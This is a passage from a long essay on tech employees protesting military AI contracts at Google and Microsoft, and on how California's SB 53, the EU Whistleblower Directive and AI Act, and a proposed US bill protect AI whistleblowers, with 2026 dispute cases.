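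At Microsoft, a group called No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. Two employees interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in April 2025 and lost their jobs. In August The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed several more employees. In September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

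| Campaign | Demand | Participants | Employer's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | About 4,000 signers and nine engineers who refused work | Staff debate, then new AI principles | Google let the contract lapse |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Protect people who warn about AI risks | 13 signers, six of them anonymous | OpenAI welcomed debate and cited its hotline | No commitment from OpenAI to the letter's principles |
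| Microsoft, 2025 | End contracts with the Israeli military | Petitioners and a small group of protesters | Dismissals and a review of the surveillance reports | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit |
| Google, Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 600 signers, later about 1,000 | A memo defending military work | Google signed the deal |

These are all well-known cases, so the table cannot show how often campaigns succeed, but it does suggest that the number of signatures is a poor predictor of the result. The Microsoft protesters were few, but they had an investigation that the company could check.

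### Should staff choose the customers?

Employers can reasonably argue that employee petitions should not decide a company's contracts. Managers answer to owners and the law for those contracts, and voters choose the government that directs the armed forces, but nobody elects the people who sign an open letter. The 1,000 signers were less than 1% of Google's workforce, based on its 2021 headcount of about 140,000. Some of the other employees may have disagreed with the letter, though the DeepMind researcher said many had not heard of it. Customers also need to know that a supplier won't drop them after a petition. And if engineers can veto contracts with the Pentagon, other engineers could veto contracts with an abortion clinic.

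Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff that working with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", as quoted in techyes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. The company also told the press that it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

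The signers of the April letter based their claim on their knowledge of the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) quotes them as saying that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses. This argument is convincing about whether a model makes too many mistakes to be trusted in a war, but less convincing about which wars a country should fight, since engineers know no more about that than other citizens.

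A company can let employees refuse military work without letting them veto customers, as one company in Widder and colleagues' survey did. More than 50 IBM employees asked for something similar in 2016. Opting out is much easier when the military product is separate from the company's other work. A researcher who improves Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon, so there may be no other project to move to.

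The argument for leaving such decisions to managers also depends on managers keeping the power to make them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract obliges it to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. Turner wrote that Google also could not veto uses. If they are right, the staff were objecting partly because their managers had given away a decision that was the managers' to make.

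### How employers translate a collective complaint

It is harder for an employer to dismiss a thousand people as difficult than one, but the employer can still grant something different from what they asked for. The Maven petitioners wanted Google to promise never to build technology for war. Google promised not to build weapons whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, which left room for much other military work. Because the promise was company policy, Google could also withdraw it, and did so in February 2025.

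The 2026 Pentagon contract did mention the employees' two main fears. It states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. In Ahmed's terms the wording is a nonperformative, but Google can still cite it as proof that it listened to its employees.

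Microsoft split its critics' complaint in two, treating the protests as misconduct and the surveillance as a possible breach of its terms of service. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, but the employees who had raised the issue were not reinstated. A company must be able to remove people who occupy an office. But by conceding only that one customer had broken a rule, Microsoft avoided the protesters' wider question of whether it should supply the Israeli military at all.

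A moral objection can also become a recruitment problem. Boag and colleagues think early open letters worked partly because companies feared losing talented staff. Turner deliberately relied on this fear. He saw Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a businessman who would not be moved by a speech about ethics, so he tried to present him with the loss of somebody irreplaceable. This was probably realistic, but an employer that sees the matter as a staffing risk can respond by hiring or by waiting for a weaker job market.

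A union contract also translates complaints, but workers negotiate the wording and can enforce it. In 2021 employees of the software company Glitch signed what Boag and colleagues call the first such contract for software engineers. It focused on basic labour rights and did not set wages. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) names AI and ICE as new reasons for Silicon Valley staff to organise. In *The Perils of Delayed Conflict* (2026), Redwine and Tan, who have organised in the industry, warn that the usual route to union recognition suits many technology workplaces badly. They say a desire for peace between workers and employers shaped that route, but organisers may need conflict.

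### Resignation as complaint

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that managers listen when people can leave, but that easy exit weakens voice because the people who care most about quality may leave first. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to complain. The Google employees who petitioned Dean fit this description, writing "We love working at Google", according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear of military*.

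Sum and colleagues found the same tension. Some workers would not join a union because they were already looking for another job, which made one organiser want to scream, "But where are you going to go?" After a round of layoffs at that organiser's company, managers offered every employee money to leave. Most accepted, including the remaining organisers, and the union dissolved. Many who left later struggled to find work that paid as well.

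A resignation can also be a form of voice, depending on who hears the reasons. Viola, the woman who learned from her union about other complaints, put everything she felt into a two-page resignation letter and read it aloud to her dean. She thought of sticking it on the wall but couldn't bring herself to, so other complainers couldn't learn from it. Ahmed also resigned in protest, but she made her reasons for leaving Goldsmiths public. "I became a leak," she says, and people with complaints of their own could then find her.

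Turner published his account in July 2026, after leaving Google. He named the people he had asked for help and released a general version of his contract terms, which staff at other companies can now use. He did not publish the full text of his petition because he had told signers it was not public. He also kept most of his lunch conversation with Dean private, so readers cannot judge how Dean saw the matter.

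Others left separately. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October because he thought Google's oversight of military AI was inadequate. Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to help run electricity grids more efficiently, left the same month. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal, and later urged colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human".

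Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of reprisals and that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. She decided that stating facts was not criticism. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, Google replied that it had safe channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Both statements could be accurate, because people can be afraid to use a channel even when its rules protect them. Google can replace people who leave months apart more easily than a group who leave together.

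Critics who leave an organisation lose access to its internal channels. On his last day, while he still had access, Turner used the internal channel to challenge Hassabis's claim that Google's AI principles had not changed, and many colleagues shared his disappointment. Hirschman also pointed out that people who leave cannot always escape what an organisation produces. Liguori no longer works on Google's AI, but she could still be affected if armies use it.

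Turner rejects the usual argument that critics should stay to keep "a seat at the table". Senior people with public commitments against autonomous weapons held such positions, he says, and the contract still had no binding limits. His objection is serious but covers only one decision. In February, Google had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as The Next Web also reported. Turner acknowledges that the review influenced the company's decision. Carrying it out presumably required someone at Google who cared about ethics.

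Dean had left Google by August 2026. Turner welcomed this because Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner noted that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal. Unless Dean explains why he left, his former colleagues cannot know whether he meant his departure as a complaint.

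## What whistleblower laws and reporting channels accept as a valid concern

The Google employees who objected to the Pentagon contract mostly thought it was wrong, not illegal. Whistleblower laws offer little protection for such objections. They forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, provided the report goes to certain recipients. An employee who wants this protection has to state her concern in a statute's terms, preferably before she tells anyone about it.

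### California's SB 53 and an older law

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The law applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In January 2026, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have done this, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies probably have by now.

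SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

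SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, even if she is wrong. She can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate, but the law does not protect her if she tells a journalist. If the company punishes her, she can sue and ask for a temporary court order. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI reasonably considers too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

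Employees not covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that covers employees in every industry. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger that is legal. SB 53 makes this law more useful by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An engineer with no safety duties can therefore report her employer for ignoring its framework. Neither law clearly covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

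Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The scope of the final wording is also unclear. LawAI points out that "covered employee" could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide.

### The European directive and the AI Act

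The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must put into national law. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff who report concerns, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. It covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and privacy. A breach can be an act that is unlawful or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, and people can report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely to happen.

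Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The protection has applied to these reports automatically only since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

To be protected under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. She can report to her employer or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell her within a further three months what they are doing about it. She can go public if an authority takes no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the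 public is in imminent danger. If she then suffers at work, a court must presume that her employer was retaliating unless the employer proves otherwise. National law must provide full compensation.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, also accepts anonymous reports from people professionally connected to the companies it supervises. They can submit these through a secure inbox described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and the office promises to say within 14 working days whether a case is within its powers. It has two other routes, one for general complaints and one for companies that build on somebody else's model, but both require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

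### The American bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or somebody at work with the authority to act, but not to the press.

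A worker who faced retaliation would file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay and damages.

The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and in August 2026 its supporters were still asking Congress to strengthen it. A House discussion draft from June also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, so Californians could both gain and lose protection under such a deal. In September, Senate negotiators were still debating what precautions to require of AI companies,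 according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### Three concerns under three sets of rules

Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon, and her managers intend to release it anyway. SB 53 protects her if she is on the safety team of a large Californian developer, but probably not if she is a contractor. In Europe she would need to connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act, which should be possible because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce such risks. The American bill would cover her in either job, but she might have to show both that the danger was real and that her managers' response was inadequate.

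SB 53 probably doesn't protect Maya, the engineer whose company's software marks down job applicants with career gaps. Her company has probably never trained a model of the size the law covers, and unfair rejections are not the deadly kind of harm it addresses. The older Californian law protects her if she reasonably believes the software illegally discriminates against women, and the federal bill would do the same. If she says only that the software is unfair to people who have been ill or out of work, she may have no protection under either. It is therefore safest for her to allege illegal discrimination, as she might have done in a complaint to the company's lawyers.

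The EU directive protects a long list of people, but it is of limited help to Maya. The legal areas it covers include privacy but not discrimination, although member states can add it. Hiring software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties that were due to apply in August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For hiring software they now start in December 2027. Until then, Maya would do better to look for a breach of data protection law.

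An engineer may think her company should not sell a model to the armed forces, even though the sale is legal. SB 53 excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Under the directive, she has no breach to report, and member states keep their own rules on classified information and national security. The American bill might help her if she complained instead that the model makes too many mistakes to be safe in a weapon, but a more accurate model would resolve that complaint without addressing her objection to the sale.

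| Concern | California | EU directive | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps make a biological weapon | Protects safety staff; other employees need a suspected violation of law | Protects staff and contractors who suspect a breach of the AI Act | Would protect staff and contractors if the company's response is inadequate |
| Hiring software penalises career gaps | Protects employees who reasonably suspect illegal discrimination | Doubtful before December 2027, unless data protection law applies | Would protect staff and contractors who reasonably suspect a violation of federal law |
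| Lawful military contract | No protection | No protection | No protection for a purely moral objection |

### Agreements to keep quiet

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

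The "Right to Warn" signers complained about such agreements the following month. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly addresses both complaints. It bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities, even if the risk does not involve a crime. Employers likewise cannot use a contract to remove the rights granted by the EU directive or the American bill.

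But a promise not to criticise an employer mainly restricts public statements, whereas SB 53 and the American bill protect reports to officials and managers. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public. Of the three, only the EU directive would protect a public warning, and only if it concerned a breach of EU law. Sofia Liguori's account of her contract with Google suggests that lifelong restrictions on criticism still existed in the industry in 2026.

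### Reporting channels inside companies

In their replies to critics, OpenAI and Google did not say who reads the reports made through OpenAI's anonymous hotline or Google's internal channels, or how often those reports lead to changes. An employee deciding whether to use these channels would want to know both.

SB 53 now requires the largest developers, at a minimum, to let covered employees report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law anonymously. Developers must give employees who report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, but not with an officer whom the report accuses. These rules address several of the failures that Ahmed's interviewees described, especially the months of silence.

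Under SB 53, an employee can use the internal reporting channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then find that this law does not protect her.

Evidence of how people use these laws and channels should improve slightly. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. Under the EU directive, member states are to provide similar figures on reports to public authorities. Neither requirement covers reports that stay inside a company, which are probably the majority. A company could easily publish how many such reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change.

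### Three disputes in 2026

The dispute that has gone furthest began at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a technology fellow who joined in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department's AI tool was supposed to save three to five days per decision. He analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool added five days on average, and nine weeks in complicated cases.

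The fellow told his supervisor and published a blog post with the department's approval. After the department put the tool back into use with the same underlying model, he went to the chief technology officer. In July 2021 the department withdrew the tool, accepting that it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. He had a performance rating of "Fully Successful" when he lost his job that month.

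A federal employee who complained about a slow tool had to present it as "gross mismanagement" to use the law that protects federal whistleblowers. The board that hears such cases dismissed his appeal without deciding whether anyone had retaliated. On 22 September 2026, a federal appeals court reversed that decision, holding that his allegations were detailed enough for the case to proceed. It has not found that his department punished him for speaking up. Getting this far took him more than five years and an unusually large set of figures. An engineer at a private company in California could not rely on "gross mismanagement" and would have to identify a law that had been broken.

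Devin Kim's case against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, is at an earlier stage. According to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), Kim feared that the chatbot Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In his lawsuit, he points out that Grok later compared itself to Hitler. This supports his judgement about the product but does not show why he lost his job.

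Kim's lawsuit against xAI presents his worry about safety as a worry about lawbreaking. Petryszyn (2026), in *Ostrzegał przed Grokiem i miał stracić pracę. Były inżynier pozywa xAI*, quotes its claim that xAI's neglect of safety practically guaranteed violations. This wording makes sense under California's older law, which requires a suspected violation. The state enacted SB 53 at the end of the month in which he was fired, too late to help him. In October 2026 a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, testified about Grok at a New York City Council hearing. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, calls the dismissal wrongful, but that is still Kim's allegation, not a court's finding.

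The third dispute involves a former research director at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, who helped bring its AI research into line with federal standards. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) summarises the complaint she filed in a federal court in Minnesota in July. She says that senior staff tried to skip or rush ethical review of several projects, and that one team deleted results to hide a 67% error rate. When she pressed a senior leader, he allegedly replied that fixing the problem would use up "political capital".

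She reported her concerns to Mayo's legal department in February 2025 and says the retaliation began within days. She received a $7,000 raise in March, which an employer might cite as evidence of goodwill. She says that weeks later managers told her to resign and called her a poor "cultural fit". Human resources found that the managers' treatment of her broke no policy. She says Mayo then laid her off, and nobody else, while she was on medical leave.

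She is suing under the False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the federal government, and under laws on disability and medical leave. None of her claims is about the quality of the AI, so she could win compensation over her leave without any court deciding whether the error rate was 67%. No court has ruled on any of it.

It is hard to prove why someone was fired, even when the timing looks bad. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use her case to argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation. The European presumption would help, but only for people whose concerns the directive covers.

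### How broad the definitions should be

Trade secrets are one reason to keep definitions narrow. An employee can harm her company by giving away an unreleased design, or harm the public by revealing a security flaw before it is fixed. But lawmakers can address these risks by limiting who receives a report instead of what it can be about. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The EU directive lets people disclose a trade secret if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal a breach.

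Employers also worry about false and tactical reports. Somebody who expects to be fired for poor work could report a danger first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that American courts presume retaliation whenever a punishment follows within 90 days of a report. This would help many honest people but also make the tactic more attractive. The employer could still defend itself with records of poor work from before the report. The directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, which seems a fair limit because it does not punish an engineer whose honest forecast about a model turns out to be wrong.

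Regulators' limited capacity is a more serious problem. LawAI warns that California's agencies need specialist expertise to judge these reports, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Reports should at least be better informed if only safety staff can make them. But a law can protect people from dismissal without guaranteeing them a full investigation. Under the directive, countries can let authorities prioritize serious cases and close minor or repetitive ones, and someone who reported a minor breach is still protected.

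Narrow definitions do the most harm when people cannot tell whether they qualify. Under SB 53, an engineer may have to estimate whether a new kind of failure would hurt more than 50 people in a single incident. New York protects reports of serious danger to even one person. Laws can also protect too few people. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under an older American corporate fraud law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress later changed the law to include subsidiaries.

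The American AI bill could repeat that mistake with outside evaluators, who test models for a developer but work for another organisation. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover these evaluators and to protect workers from threats to their immigration status. They also want to remove the words "appropriately respond", because a company could call almost any response appropriate. The case for these changes is strong, and they would mostly help people who already have a danger or a violation to report.

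Whistleblower protections would do little for an engineer who objects to a lawful military contract. Protecting every moral objection in the same way would make it hard for a company to manage staff who oppose its ordinary business, and courts would have to decide which objections were sincere. A right to decline particular work would suit the engineer better, because she could use it without accusing anyone of breaking the law.
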